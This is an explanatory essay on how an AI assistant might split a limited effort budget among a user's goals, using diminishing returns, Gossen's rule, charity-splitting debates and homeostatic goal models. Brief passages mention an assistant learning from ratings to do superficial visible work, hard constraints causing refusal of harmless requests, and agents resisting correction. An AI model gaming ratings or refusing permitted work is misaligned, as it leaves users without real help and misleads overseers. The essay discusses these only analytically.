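# When an AI Assistant Should Balance a User's Goals and When It Should Concentrate on One

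## The problem of dividing effort among several goals

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a browser and an email account. People often give one assistant several goals at once. The assistant has a limited effort budget, which is the time, money, tokens (the units of text by which providers measure a model's work) or actions it can spend across all the user's goals, so effort spent on one goal is unavailable to the others. The assistant can concentrate, which means putting all or nearly all of its effort into one goal, or it can balance, which means giving several goals a share. Economists have long studied choices of this form in consumption and production, and moral philosophers have studied a related problem, the distribution of benefits among people. Both literatures are relevant to the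 assistant's choice, but each applies only in part.

Suppose a user gives an assistant three goals: find a new job, find a flat, and plan a holiday. The assistant has four hours. If it puts h hours into a goal, the result has a value to the user of

$a \ln(1+h)$

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a weight: 6 for the job search, 3 for the flat search and 1 for the holiday. A goal that gets no time has no value, and the value of the whole morning's work is the sum over the three goals. The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter, since multiplying all three weights by ten would change no decision. A real assistant would have to work the weights out from what it knows of the user, which is hard. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, count putting different objectives on a common scale among the unsolved problems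 of their field.

The logarithm is an assumption too, though a common one. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the pattern, in which each doubling of effort brings the same improvement. In the formula above, the quantity that doubles is 1 + h. The job search therefore gains 4.16 in its first hour and another 4.16 over the next two hours, and it would need four more hours to gain 4.16 again. The post leaves open whether extra computation spent on reasoning follows this curve.

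### The next hour and the average hour

The average value of time spent on a goal is the total value divided by the hours, $a\ln(1+h)/h$. The marginal value is the extra value per hour from a small amount of additional effort, which for this curve is $a/(1+h)$. *Leibniz 3.1.1*, from CORE Econ's online economics textbook, draws the same distinction for a student whose exam grade depends on daily hours of study. The student's average product is the grade divided by the hours, and the marginal product is how much one more hour would add to the grade, with everything else held constant.

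Confusing the average return on past hours with the return on the next hour leads to bad decisions. Say the assistant has worked on the job search for three hours and has one hour left. The job search has produced 8.32 so far, an average of 2.77 an hour, but a fourth hour would add only 1.34. An hour on the flat search, which the assistant hasn't started, would produce 2.08, so switching is better by 0.74. An assistant that compares 2.08 with the average of 2.77 will wrongly stay with the job search. That average is high because of the early hours, and the assistant's next choice doesn't change what they produced.

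So the best next step depends on what a bit more effort would add to each goal from where that goal now stands. After three hours, the job search offers 1.5 per hour at the margin, the flat search 3 and the holiday 1. The job search is still the most important goal by a wide margin, and it is still the wrong place for the next ten minutes. (The rule of equal marginal value extends this comparison from the next step to the whole budget.)

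### Where the curve bends

Between an hour of work and a verdict on the whole morning there are several steps. Effort produces progress, meaning how far the goal has advanced. Progress has some value to the user. An aggregation rule then turns the values of the separate goals into one ranking of outcomes. In symbols, for the many rules that work by adding,

$W = \sum_i G(v_i(p_i(h_i)))$

where $p_i$ turns hours on goal i into progress, $v_i$ turns progress into value, and $G$ sets how much each level of value counts in the total. Any of these functions can be a straight line or can flatten out as it rises.

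Whether each extra hour of effort produces less progress than the last depends on the work. In a job search, for example, the first hour might turn up most of the suitable vacancies and the fourth only a few more. One can check this by looking at records of what the assistant found in each hour.

Whether further progress toward a goal becomes less valuable depends on the user. The assistant might keep finding suitable flats at a steady rate, but the user can view only so many and will rent one, so the thirtieth listing is worth much less than the third. To judge this, one has to know what the user would do with another listing, which search records don't show.

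The bend in the aggregation rule, by contrast, reflects a judgement about how the goals should count together. Even if the values are right, and one unit of value on the holiday matters exactly as much to the user as one unit on the job, someone could still hold that a unit should count for more when it goes to a goal that is doing badly. Search records and facts about how useful a thirtieth listing is can't settle whether it should.

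Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* distinguishes diminishing returns from giving priority to the worse off, although it discusses people, not goals. Parfit treats the idea that extra resources do less for people who already have a lot as an empirical generalisation with exceptions, since the better-off person would sometimes gain more. Parfit's Priority View also holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This is a moral claim, so no measurement of who gains how much can count against it. To keep the two ideas apart, Parfit defines the units in the examples so that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit at every level. Anyone arguing for extra weight on a neglected goal needs to compare equal benefits in the same way, or the argument will rest partly on diminishing returns.

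*The Well-Rounded Life* (Hurka, 1987) sets out the nearest counterpart for one person's goals, the view that a life may be better for having a balance of different intrinsic goods, such as knowledge and achievement. After taking into account the practical costs and benefits of seeking balance, Hurka concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialisation. The view may not apply to a goal like finding a flat, which most people want for the sake of other things. But a user could care about the balance among their goals for its own sake, and the assistant could ask whether they do.

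Most disputes about balance confuse these bends with one another. "You've done enough on the job search" can mean that more searching will turn up little, that the user already has as many interviews as one person can attend, or that the user should now spend time on the flat regardless. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, found experimental evidence of this confusion. Their subjects judged distributions of money or life expectancy among people and sensibly gave less weight to gains at the high end. When the subjects rated how good each individual outcome was, their ratings also rose more slowly at the high end. They then judged distributions described in terms of these ratings, which already included the decline, and discounted the high end again to an equivalent degree. Greene and Baron call this the overextension of a reasonable heuristic.

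A defender of the Priority View could reply that the subjects were right, since on that view benefits to the better off matter less. That reply works less well for another of the experiments, in which people were risk averse about gambles over utility as well as over money, because a gamble by itself has no worse-off party to favour. The practical danger for an assistant is double counting. If a user scores outcomes out of ten, the scores probably reflect diminishing returns already, and an assistant that adjusts them for diminishing returns again will spread its effort more thinly than the user wants.

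The cause of the diminishing returns also matters when circumstances change. The curve $6\ln(1+h)$ could arise because each extra hour of job searching produces less progress, or because progress is steady but each extra unit of it is worth less to the user. With four hours to divide, the best division is the same in both cases. Now suppose a better search tool makes progress proportional to hours. In the first case, the values become 6h, 3h and h, and the assistant should put all four hours into the job search. In the second case, progress was already proportional to hours, so the assistant has the same reason as before to spread its effort. An assistant that had learned only the combined curve could not tell whether to concentrate its hours or spread them.

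The running example uses the simpler reading. Progress on every goal is ln(1+h), the weight a converts progress into value, and the aggregation rule is a plain sum.

### What balance can mean

A user who asks for balance may have any of several divisions in mind, and in the example they come out very differently.

| Division of the four hours | Job | Flat | Holiday | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
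| Everything on the job search | 4 h | 0 | 0 | 9.66 |
| Equal effort | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 20 min | 8.47 |
| Equal value on each goal | 16 min | 36 min | 3 h 8 min | 4.25 |
| At least half an hour each | 2 h 40 min | 50 min | 30 min | 10.02 |
| Three hours and one hour | 3 h | 1 h | 0 | 10.40 |

Equal effort, which gives every goal the same hours, is easy to carry out and for the user to check. Here it does worse than ignoring two of the goals, because the weights are so uneven.

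Dividing effort for equal results also requires choosing how to measure results. If the measure is progress, equal results and equal effort give the same division in this example, since all three goals have the same progress curve. If the measure is value, each goal reaches a value of about 1.42, which takes sixteen minutes for the job search and more than three of the four hours for the holiday. Leximin, the rule that puts the worst-served goal first, leads to the same division. A user would be unlikely to want this. Equal results looks much better when the goals matter about equally and one of them is slow.

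A guaranteed minimum, or floor, sets aside something for each goal and leaves the rest of the budget to go wherever it adds most. With a floor of half an hour, the total is 10.02, which is 0.38 less than the division in the last row, where the holiday gets nothing. Someone who says "and please don't forget the holiday" is probably asking for a floor, and the loss is small enough that an assistant could reasonably grant it without further discussion. A floor can also apply to results, such as one workable itinerary, and then the loss depends on how long the itinerary takes.

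### Several users, and things the assistant must not do

If the job search, the flat search and the holiday belonged to three different people sharing one assistant, the arithmetic would be the same, but the moral question would change. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, explain why with two cases. In the first, Albert, a child with seriously impaired sight, has a utility of 0.8, and he will stay at that level if a stranger intervenes. Otherwise, he has an even chance of full sight (1) or somewhat worse sight (say, 0.7). His expected utility is then 0.85, so the stranger can leave things alone and tell Albert that this was the best anyone could do for him. In the second case, the chance of full sight goes to Bob, who has the same impairment, while Albert still bears the risk of worse sight. The expected utilities summed over both children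 are the same as in the first case, 1.65 without intervention and 1.60 with it. But the stranger can now tell Albert only that he bore the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some losses are acceptable in the one-child trade-off but not in the trade-off between children, and that a rule that only adds up utilities cannot account for the difference.

As with Albert in the earlier case, the user whose holiday goes unplanned is the same person who gets the better job, so arguments from fairness between people do not directly support balancing one user's goals. The case for balance has to rest on the shape of the curves or on what the user wants. A person whose priorities change over time is an awkward intermediate case. Smith and colleagues list an individual's present and predicted priorities alongside the priorities of different people. In August, with nothing booked,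 the user may think poorly of how they ranked their goals in March, but they are still the same person, who now has the better job.

Prohibitions also need separate treatment. Suppose the user adds that their current employer must not find out about the job search. If the assistant treated secrecy as a fourth goal with a large weight, a good enough vacancy would justify a breach, which is not what the user meant. In a survey of training methods, *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) distinguishes trade-offs, such as a weighted sum, from hard constraints, under which the system maximises helpfulness only among policies whose expected harm stays below a set limit. A prohibition like this mostly removes options and takes few of the four hours, whereas a floor takes its hours whether or not they do much good.

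Paunova recommends hard constraints for safety, but grants that they can make a model refuse harmless requests and that it is often unclear what should count as one. Brevity, for example, could be a limit or a preference. Smith and colleagues are less keen on strict thresholds. On a toy problem called BreakableBottles, their agent finished sooner when it traded safety against performance cautiously but flexibly than when it had to secure a set amount of safety first. This result is a reason not to turn every preference into a prohibition, but it has little bearing on the case of the employer, where the user has ruled out the trade-off.

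### Why the question arises for AI

Nowé, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observed that most research on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and on planning assumed either one objective or a simple linear combination of several. If each objective also grows in proportion to effort, no split can beat putting all the effort into one objective. Suppose the curves in the example were straight lines, so that the total was 6 times the hours on the job search, plus 3 times the hours on the flat search, plus the hours on the holiday. Each hour on the job search would then add 6, however many came before. Spending all four hours there would yield 24, an even split would yield 13.3, and every minute moved to another goal would lower the total. Raising the flat's weight from 3 to 5.9 would not change the best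 plan, but raising it to 6.1 would move the entire budget to the flat search. A split could match concentrating only if the highest weights were exactly tied.

*AETDICE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, says that a weighted sum cannot capture preferences for fairness or balance, and that recent work has turned to concave functions, which flatten as they rise, to express them. This is right about balance wanted for its own sake, but a weighted sum can still produce balance as a by-product. In the running example, the total is a weighted sum of progress, yet the best use of the last hour was to switch away from the most important goal. A weighted sum sends all the effort to one goal when progress on each goal also rises in a straight line with effort.

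Assistants built on language models do not usually maximise an explicit sum of this kind, but they also have limited effort to divide. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tests models on sets of six problems under one shared budget, with and without tools, and compares the results with the same models' performance on single problems. The models persistently fell short of their single-problem ability, and neither a larger budget nor access to tools uniformly closed the gap. The test uses reasoning problems rather than a user's goals, so the result is more about how well models divide effort than about how a user would want it divided.

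## Diminishing returns and the rule of equal marginal value

An assistant can decide what to do next by comparing how much a little more effort would add to each goal. If every goal has diminishing returns and the values add up, the same comparison gives the best way to divide all the available effort. Every goal that gets some effort then ends with the same marginal value, and a goal gets none if its first minute would add less than that. Economists call this Gossen's second law, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen, who published it in 1854 for a person spending money on different goods.

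### Deriving the rule

Suppose the assistant plans two hours on the job search and two on the flat search. After two hours, the job search has a marginal value of 6/3, or 2 per hour, and the flat search 3/3, or 1. Moving a minute from the flat search to the job search would gain about twice as much value as it loses, so this plan can't be the best one. Moving minutes keeps adding value until the job search has three hours and the flat search has one, when both marginal values are 1.5. The holiday's marginal value remains lower, at 1, because it has no time that the assistant could move to the other goals.

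For the general case, write $V_i(h_i)$ for the value of goal i after $h_i$ hours and B for the budget. The assistant wants the largest possible $\sum_i V_i(h_i)$, with hours that add up to B and no negative hours. Lagrange's method replaces the limit on hours with a price λ for each hour, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

$\sum_i V_i(h_i) - \lambda \sum_i h_i$

Once the price is fixed, the goals no longer compete, and the assistant can settle each one separately. It adds time to a goal for as long as the marginal value $V_i'(h_i)$ is above the price, and then stops. This leaves

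$V_i'(h_i) = \lambda$ for a goal that gets time, and $V_i'(0) \le \lambda$ for a goal that gets none.

At the right price, the chosen hours add up to exactly B. If they add up to more, the price is too low, and if they add up to less, it is too high.

No other plan can do better. A curve with diminishing returns never rises above its tangent, so if another plan gives $k_i$ hours to goal i, then $V_i(k_i) \le V_i(h_i) + \lambda(k_i - h_i)$. When these inequalities are summed over the goals, the terms in λ cancel because both plans use B hours, so the other plan's total value is no higher. The argument fails for goals that have value only when finished, because their curves can rise above their tangents.

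Economists call λ a shadow price. It measures how much the total would rise with one more hour of budget, and it is useful when the user could buy more of the assistant's time.

### The running example with four hours and with ten

On the curve $a\ln(1+h)$, the marginal value is $a/(1+h)$. Setting it equal to λ gives $h = a/\lambda - 1$. The three weights add up to 10, so if all three goals get time, the hours add up to $10/\lambda - 3$. With a budget of ten hours, λ is 10/13, or about 0.77, and the split is 6.8 hours for the job search, 2.9 for the flat search and 0.3 for the holiday.

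With four hours, the same formula gives the holiday minus 0.3 hours. That is impossible, so the holiday gets zero and the other two goals must satisfy $9/\lambda - 2 = 4$. This gives $\lambda = 1.5$ and a split of 3, 1 and 0 hours. Leaving out the holiday is correct because its first minute would add value at a rate of 1 per hour, which is less than $\lambda$.

| Budget | Job | Flat | Holiday | Shadow price of an hour |
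|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 4 h | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 7 h | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 h | 6.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 17 h | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The assistant spends no time on the flat search until the budget passes one hour, and none on the holiday until it passes seven. If each extra hour of the assistant's time requires the user to give up something they value at 1, they should extend a four-hour budget but not a ten-hour one.

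With ten hours, the best plan that ignores the holiday reaches a total of 16.64, and the best plan overall, which includes it, reaches 16.67. The difference is so small that even a slight preference from the user for some holiday planning should decide the matter.

### Taking the best next step

An assistant can reach the same answer without solving for a common marginal value. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (2026) describes the standard greedy procedure for resources that come in whole units. Every activity starts at zero, and each unit goes where it adds most to the total until the units run out. The result is optimal when each activity has diminishing returns.

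The proof in *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* (2026) uses an exchange argument. Suppose there are M units to hand out, and we list how much each possible unit on each activity would add. If a plan includes a unit outside the M largest and omits one of the M largest, swapping them can't lower the total. Diminishing returns make the swap possible because an activity's third unit never adds more than its first or second, so it never has to come before them.

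In the example, successive hours on the job search add 4.16, 2.43, 1.73 and 1.34. The first two hours on the flat search add 2.08 and 1.22, and the first hour on the holiday adds 0.69. An assistant with four one-hour blocks picks job, job, flat, job, which is the 3, 1, 0 split again. With ten one-hour blocks, the split is 7, 3 and 0, and the holiday would get an hour only if there were at least twelve blocks. Six-minute blocks give exactly 6.8, 2.9 and 0.3 hours. *Learning to Allocate Resources with Censored Feedback* also shows that the greedy split approaches the continuous optimum as the steps shrink. An assistant that works in long blocks will tend to leave out small goals that should get twenty minutes.

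To use the greedy procedure, the assistant only has to estimate the value of the next step on each goal, rather than the whole curve, and it can revise those estimates as it goes. This makes it the more realistic of the two methods for an assistant that has just learned its user's goals.

So an assistant that always takes the best next step will often balance its effort without being told to. How soon it does depends on how quickly returns diminish relative to the budget. In the first hour, the job search's marginal value falls from 6 to 3, which is the flat search's starting value. If the job search's marginal value took ten times as long to fall, following $6/(1+h/10)$, the job search would remain the best option for ten hours and take all of a ten-hour budget.

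In the straight-line version of the example, an additional hour is worth 6 at any budget, so the other two goals never get any time. The rule doesn't guarantee any goal a share, so a user who wants that guarantee has to ask for a minimum allocation or a different aggregation rule.

### Landsburg's argument for giving to one charity

In the best-known argument for concentrating, the Slate column *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that a donor who cares about the recipients should give everything to a single charity. A donor who gives $100 to the aid agency CARE has judged it the best use of $100. Unless that gift changes the comparison, CARE is also the best use of the next $100, and sending it to the American Cancer Society instead amounts to admitting that the first gift was a mistake. Investors and golfers have more reason to diversify because their first choice changes what they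 need next. Two hours of golf noticeably reduce a person's need for exercise, but one donor's money leaves the number of hungry children almost unchanged.

This is mathematically another form of the linear case. The good that charities do may well be a curved function of their total funds, but a small gift covers so little of the curve that the section is nearly straight. The whole gift should therefore go to the charity with the highest marginal value. *The one charity theorem* gives the same proof and cautiously extends it to donated time.

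Suppose other people had already put a thousand hours into each of the three goals in the running example. The marginal values would be 6/1001, 3/1001 and 1/1001, and the job search would have a higher marginal value than the flat search until it had received another 1,001 hours. A volunteer with four hours should spend all four on the job search, although the curves are the same as before.

The argument's premises are that the gift is too small to change its own marginal value, that the donor cares about results, and that the ranking of the charities is settled.

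#### Is the assistant's effort small?

An assistant's effort is usually large enough to change the marginal value of a user's goal. In the job search example, the user starts from nothing, the assistant may do most of the work, and a single hour halves the marginal value of the next. Econlib (2008), an economics website, argues that no donor's gift will turn the world's most important cause into the second most important unless the donor is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, but an hour of the assistant's work is enough to move the job search from first place to second. Balancing makes sense when the assistant's effort pushes the leading goal's marginal value below the runner-up's, which takes only a few minutes if the two are nearly tied.

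Defenders of the argument accept this exception. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013) recommends one charity "with plenty of room for more funding" and exempts donors who can fill that room. It also responds to the objection of a donor who cares about several issues, whose position is close to that of a user with several goals. It argues that one issue will be the most pressing at any given time, so the donor should concentrate on it. This is good advice for an assistant planning the next ten minutes, but over four hours the most pressing goal will change, partly because of the assistant's own work.

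In this respect, an assistant is more like a large foundation than a small donor. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) tries to equalise marginal returns across its global health work. Its staff convert gains in health and income into one unit, compare how much good the next dollar would do in each area, and move money to areas where it would do more.

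Oehlsen describes a hypothetical grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Preventive malaria drugs cost about $5 to $6.50 per child per year, so the grantmaker spends on malaria until another dollar there would save no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. The grantmaker may then fund both, with a much larger malaria programme. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point. In the running example, the assistant reaches a similar point after one hour of job searching.

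*Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden, 2019) similarly concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grantmakers and not to typical individual donors. Landsburg's premise can still hold for an assistant whose work is a small part of a large project. If a user asks for four hours of help with an open-source program that hundreds of people maintain, and one kind of bug is clearly the most harmful, the assistant can reasonably spend all four hours on that kind of bug.

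#### Are results all that matter?

In Landsburg's test for donors, someone plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then hears that another person is giving $100 to CARE. Hardly anyone would cancel their own gift to CARE because of this news. But if CARE is still the best choice after a stranger gives it $100, it is also still the best choice after the donor does, so the plan to switch tomorrow must have some other motive. Landsburg concludes that the donor wants the satisfaction of having helped several causes.

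For an assistant, the test gives the opposite result. Suppose a friend of the user has already spent three hours on the job search, and the assistant has four hours of its own. The best split of the combined seven hours is five for the job and two for the flat, so the assistant should spend two hours on each. It should treat the friend's work exactly as it would its own, and here a concern for results leads it to switch.

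An assistant could still spread its effort for the wrong reason. Three short progress notes might at first please a user more than one good shortlist. If a developer trains the assistant on users' ratings, it could learn to do a little visible work on everything, regardless of what that work achieves.

#### Is the ranking settled?

A donor who is unsure which charity is best does better to give every dollar to their best guess, as long as that guess stays fixed. Donors often give this uncertainty as their reason for splitting gifts, but Giving What We Can compares the choice to one between two lottery tickets, with 60% and 50% chances of winning. The second ticket might win when the first loses, but the first is still the better bet for every dollar. This argument doesn't fully settle whether uncertainty is a reason to diversify.

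An assistant's best guess soon changes as it learns more. An hour of flat hunting may show that rents are far above what the user can pay, and one question to the user may reveal that the holiday is a honeymoon. Giving What We Can counts new information as a good reason to support a second charity. *Philanthropic diversification*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that active donors to several charities may find it easier to learn about each of them. A quick look at every goal can likewise teach the assistant enough to be worth the time. This justifies spending a few minutes on the holiday, which is far less than an equal share.

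### Replies from the debate on donations

The blog post *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) objects that giving to charity A doesn't imply that A is worthier than B, since a donor can care about the recipients of both. This is true, and a fair complaint about how Landsburg put the point. It matters most when the donor has no complete ranking. But the mathematical argument requires only that the donor wants to do the most good with a fixed sum and thinks the next dollar does more at A.

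In *On giving to charity*, Salmon disputes Landsburg's assumption that a donor has a fixed sum to give. If someone gives their $1,000 for the year to cancer research in January and an earthquake then devastates Honduras, the victims get nothing under that assumption, but the donor would probably find another $500. Salmon also observes that most people find it easier to give $50 each to three charities than $150 to one, so a rule against splitting might reduce what they give.

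This reply applies to assistants better than it may seem to. A user who has set aside four hours may well add a fifth if the assistant reports that it hasn't started on the holiday and could produce a decent itinerary in half an hour. An assistant that drops the holiday without saying so never learns whether the user would have added the time. When the budget is this flexible, the assistant should report what another hour would add, which is the shadow price of the user's time.

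Another reply concerns donors who all reason alike. *Dialogue on Donation Splitting*, from the same community, gives the example of a thousand people with $1,000 each and two good charities. Charity A is better at present but will hit diminishing returns, so the best split of the million dollars is $700,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If everyone separately gives to the charity that looks best, A gets the full million. The donors can avoid this by each giving $700 to A and $300 to B, or by giving in turn and checking a running total for each charity. One participant came to think that such over-funding is a small to medium problem among real donors. The other pointed out that someone who knows what the others will do should still give everything to the best remaining option.

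The problem may be worse for an assistant that runs several copies of itself, because the copies start from the same information and are likely to reason in the same way. Suppose it gives four copies an hour each, and each copy chooses a goal before any work has begun. The first hour adds 4.16 on the job search and 2.08 on the flat search, so all four copies correctly follow the greedy rule and choose the job search. Even if none of them repeats another's work, the total is 9.66, against 10.40 for the best split. The assistant should have assigned the goals centrally, or kept a count that all the copies could read before they chose.

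### A common price for computation

*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the equal-marginal rule to language models answering a batch of questions with a shared token budget. The usual practice is to allow every question the same number of tokens. The paper's method, CLEAR, instead sets one shadow price per token for the whole batch and uses it to decide how many tokens each question gets.

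The curves in this problem are S-shaped. Too short an attempt at a mathematics problem earns nothing, accuracy then climbs quickly, and beyond some length more reasoning adds little and can even hurt. Wan and colleagues model the value of t tokens as zero up to a threshold τ and after that as

$\alpha (t-\tau) e^{-\beta (t-\tau)}$

where α sets how steeply value first rises and β how soon it levels off. For a given price λ, the best stopping point is where the slope of this curve equals λ. Because the curve starts flat, a second check is necessary. The value at the stopping point has to exceed λt, the cost of all the tokens, including the ones before the threshold that achieved nothing. If it doesn't, the question gets no tokens at all, which Wan and colleagues call rational abandonment. The program then raises or lowers the price until total demand fits the budget.

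A small separate model predicts each question's threshold from the question's text. It learned this from the lengths of the main model's solutions to other problems. CLEAR uses the same values of α and β for the whole batch.

The researchers tested CLEAR on batches of 500 mathematics problems. These are the percentages answered correctly in the batch with a balanced mix of difficulty:

| Average tokens per question | Equal shares | Drop the harder half when tokens are short | CLEAR | Solution lengths known in advance |
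|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 19.0 |
| 512 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 21.6 |
| 1,024 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| 2,048 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 26.0 |

CLEAR's advantage over equal shares is greatest when tokens are scarce. In a batch of mostly easy problems, it raised accuracy from 9% to 33% at 256 tokens per question but made no difference at 2,048. With a different model, it raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.5 percentage points on three sets of programming tasks.

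Most of the gain at 256 tokens seems to come from dropping some questions, and less from the exact marginal-value cutoff. Dropping the harder half achieves more than two thirds of the improvement at 256 tokens and does slightly better than CLEAR at 512. Allocating tokens in proportion to each question's predicted length, without dropping any, scored 0.6% at 256 tokens, worse than equal shares. Under a tight budget, this method gives the most tokens to the questions the model is least likely to finish.

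Unlike a user's goals, the questions in the batch all count the same, and nobody was waiting for answers to the ones that CLEAR abandoned. The method is also harder to apply to a small number of goals. When the price rises past the point where a question is worthwhile, its demand drops to zero all at once, so there may be no price that uses the budget exactly. The leftover budget is minor with 500 questions, but it could be hours with three goals.

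*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the same principle to deciding how many times a model should attempt each question before taking a majority vote. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success after $m$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$, and the next attempt adds $p(1-p)^m$. This gain shrinks with every attempt, so the greedy procedure, which gives each new attempt to the question where it adds the most, finds the best allocation. Because attempts come in whole units, the gains need only fall on either side of a common threshold. The last extra attempt on each question added at least that much, and the next would add at most that much.

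To estimate p, the method first makes two attempts at every question. If the answers agree, it stops there. It divides the remaining attempts equally among the questions where the answers differ. For example, if it has sixteen attempts for four questions and the answers agree on two of them, the other two get six attempts each in total. Across five models and five benchmarks, Nguyen reports an average gain of 2.3 percentage points over dividing attempts equally among all questions, mostly at small budgets. If the first two attempts agree on a wrong answer, the question gets no more attempts.

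CLEAR takes computation away from hard questions, and Nguyen's method moves it towards uncertain ones. Both follow the rule of equal marginal value, but they differ because the returns to added computation differ. A hard proof cut off halfway is worth nothing, while a fifth attempt at a doubtful question may change the majority answer. An assistant applying the rule therefore has to find out how the returns to each goal change with added effort. Wan and colleagues could train their predictor on a large stock of solved mathematics problems, and Nguyen could make two attempts at every question that used little computation. An assistant helping one person with a job search has to rely mostly on the first hour's results and what the user tells it.

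## Goals that can be finished and goals that pay only when finished

For every goal so far, each further hour of work has added a little less than the last. Many tasks people give an assistant don't follow this pattern. More flat hunting is pointless once the user has signed a lease, and a half-completed visa form is useless.

### When a goal has had enough

Satiation is the point past which more progress on a goal adds no value or does harm. A goal can have diminishing returns without ever satiating. On the job-search curve, $6\ln(1+h)$, the hundredth hour still adds about 0.06, and the total grows without limit. A curve like $1-e^{-h}$ never exceeds 1, but it doesn't satiate either, because every hour still adds a little. A goal can also satiate without diminishing returns beforehand. If twelve guests are coming, the first twelve chairs are equally useful and a thirteenth adds nothing.

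Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956, means stopping a search at the first option that is good enough, even if a better one would still be worth having. An assistant that satisfices might take the first flat under £1,200 a month, although the user would have been happier paying £1,000. With a spare afternoon, it could sensibly lower the limit and search again. If the goal had satiated, so that a better flat would add no value for the user, the assistant should spend the afternoon on something else.

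An assistant can end up serving several goals even when returns are linear, if goals yield nothing more once finished. Suppose three goals are worth 3, 2 and 1 per hour, and the first two are finished after two hours each. With four hours, the assistant should finish the first goal and then the second, for a total of 10. An even split across all three would yield 8, and spending all four hours on the first would yield 6. The assistant works on one goal at a time but gives two goals equal time overall. Reversing the order also yields 10, but if the user interrupts after three hours, starting with the first goal yields 8 and starting with the second yields only 7.

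The same thing can happen in the running example if the user can attend only as many interviews as two hours of job searching will produce. The value of the job search then stops rising at 6.59. The earlier split of three hours for the job and one for the flat now wastes an hour and gives a total value of 8.67, compared with 9.89 for two hours on each. It is hard to know where the limit lies. For example, a user who has accepted a job offer by phone may not think to tell the assistant, which will go on finding vacancies.

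### When too much does harm

Some goals have a right amount, and overshooting is bad for the goal itself. Biologists call the regulation of such quantities homeostasis, as when a body holds its temperature near 37 degrees. A job seeker might want about three interviews a week, because with none the search stalls and with nine there is no time to prepare. A simple score for goals like this is

$U = -\sum_i w_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2$

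where $x_i$ is the current level of goal i, $x_i^*$ is its set point (the right amount), and $w_i$ is its weight. The best possible score is zero. Because the formula squares the deviations, one goal that is four units off costs 16, while two goals of equal weight that are each two units off cost 8 together.

Under this formula, an assistant does better to divide its time among goals than to finish them one at a time. Suppose all three goals in the running example start 3 units short of their set points, with weights of 6, 3 and 1, and an hour of work closes one unit. The marginal value of an hour is $2w_i$ times the remaining gap, so it falls steadily to zero as the gap closes. With four hours, the best split is 2 hours 20 minutes on the job search and 1 hour 40 minutes on the flat, which leaves a penalty of 17. Completing the job search before starting on the flat leaves a penalty of 21.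 After nine hours all three goals are at their set points, and the assistant should stop, even if the user has paid for ten hours.

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, trained simulated agents on four needs of this kind. The agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places, and each internal level fell slightly with every step. The researchers measured the overall shortfall as

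$D = \sqrt{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^4}$

where $h_i$ is the level of need i and $h_i^*$ its set point, and rewarded an agent whenever D fell. For a single need, D is just the squared deviation. For several, it punishes neglect harder than a sum of squares does: one need that is four units off gives 16, and two that are two units off give 5.7.

One agent learned from this combined score. Another had a separate learning module for each need and chose the move with the highest total rating across the modules. The modular agent reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through, the researchers held one level at 20, although its set point was 5. The single-score agent then lost control of the other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. The experiment used a toy world and tested how agents learn, not what goals they should have. Still, it is a reason to track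 a user's goals separately, since a goal that nobody can meet may otherwise disrupt work on the rest.

### Pihlakas's proposal and its risks

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas, who also worked on the review by Smith and colleagues, argues that developers should train AI on homeostatic goals. Most biological needs are bounded, so an unbounded reward describes them poorly. Eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, but a weighted sum would allow that trade. Bounded goals should also make an AI safer. An agent with a target of about 100 paperclips can make them and then stop, and an agent built to expect its targets to change has little reason to resist correction.

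For goals with no natural limit, such as money, Pihlakas proposes value curves with diminishing returns. The research programme aims to show that these principles improve alignment, measure how badly current systems follow them, and find training methods that do better. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces a set of small simulated worlds for measuring this, and BioBlue later tested language models on simplified versions of them.

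Pihlakas names several risks. If a developer chooses a set point badly, the agent will hold that goal at the wrong level, and may damage goals with good set points while chasing a target it can't reach. An agent with many goals can become paralysed, although a pause is welcome when it should be asking a person. Someone can exploit the agent by pushing one of its levels far out of range, which forces it to respond. For example, a letting agent who keeps saying that a flat is about to go could pull an assistant away from the job search. If other developers keep building unbounded maximisers, those systems may gain power at the expense of the moderate ones.

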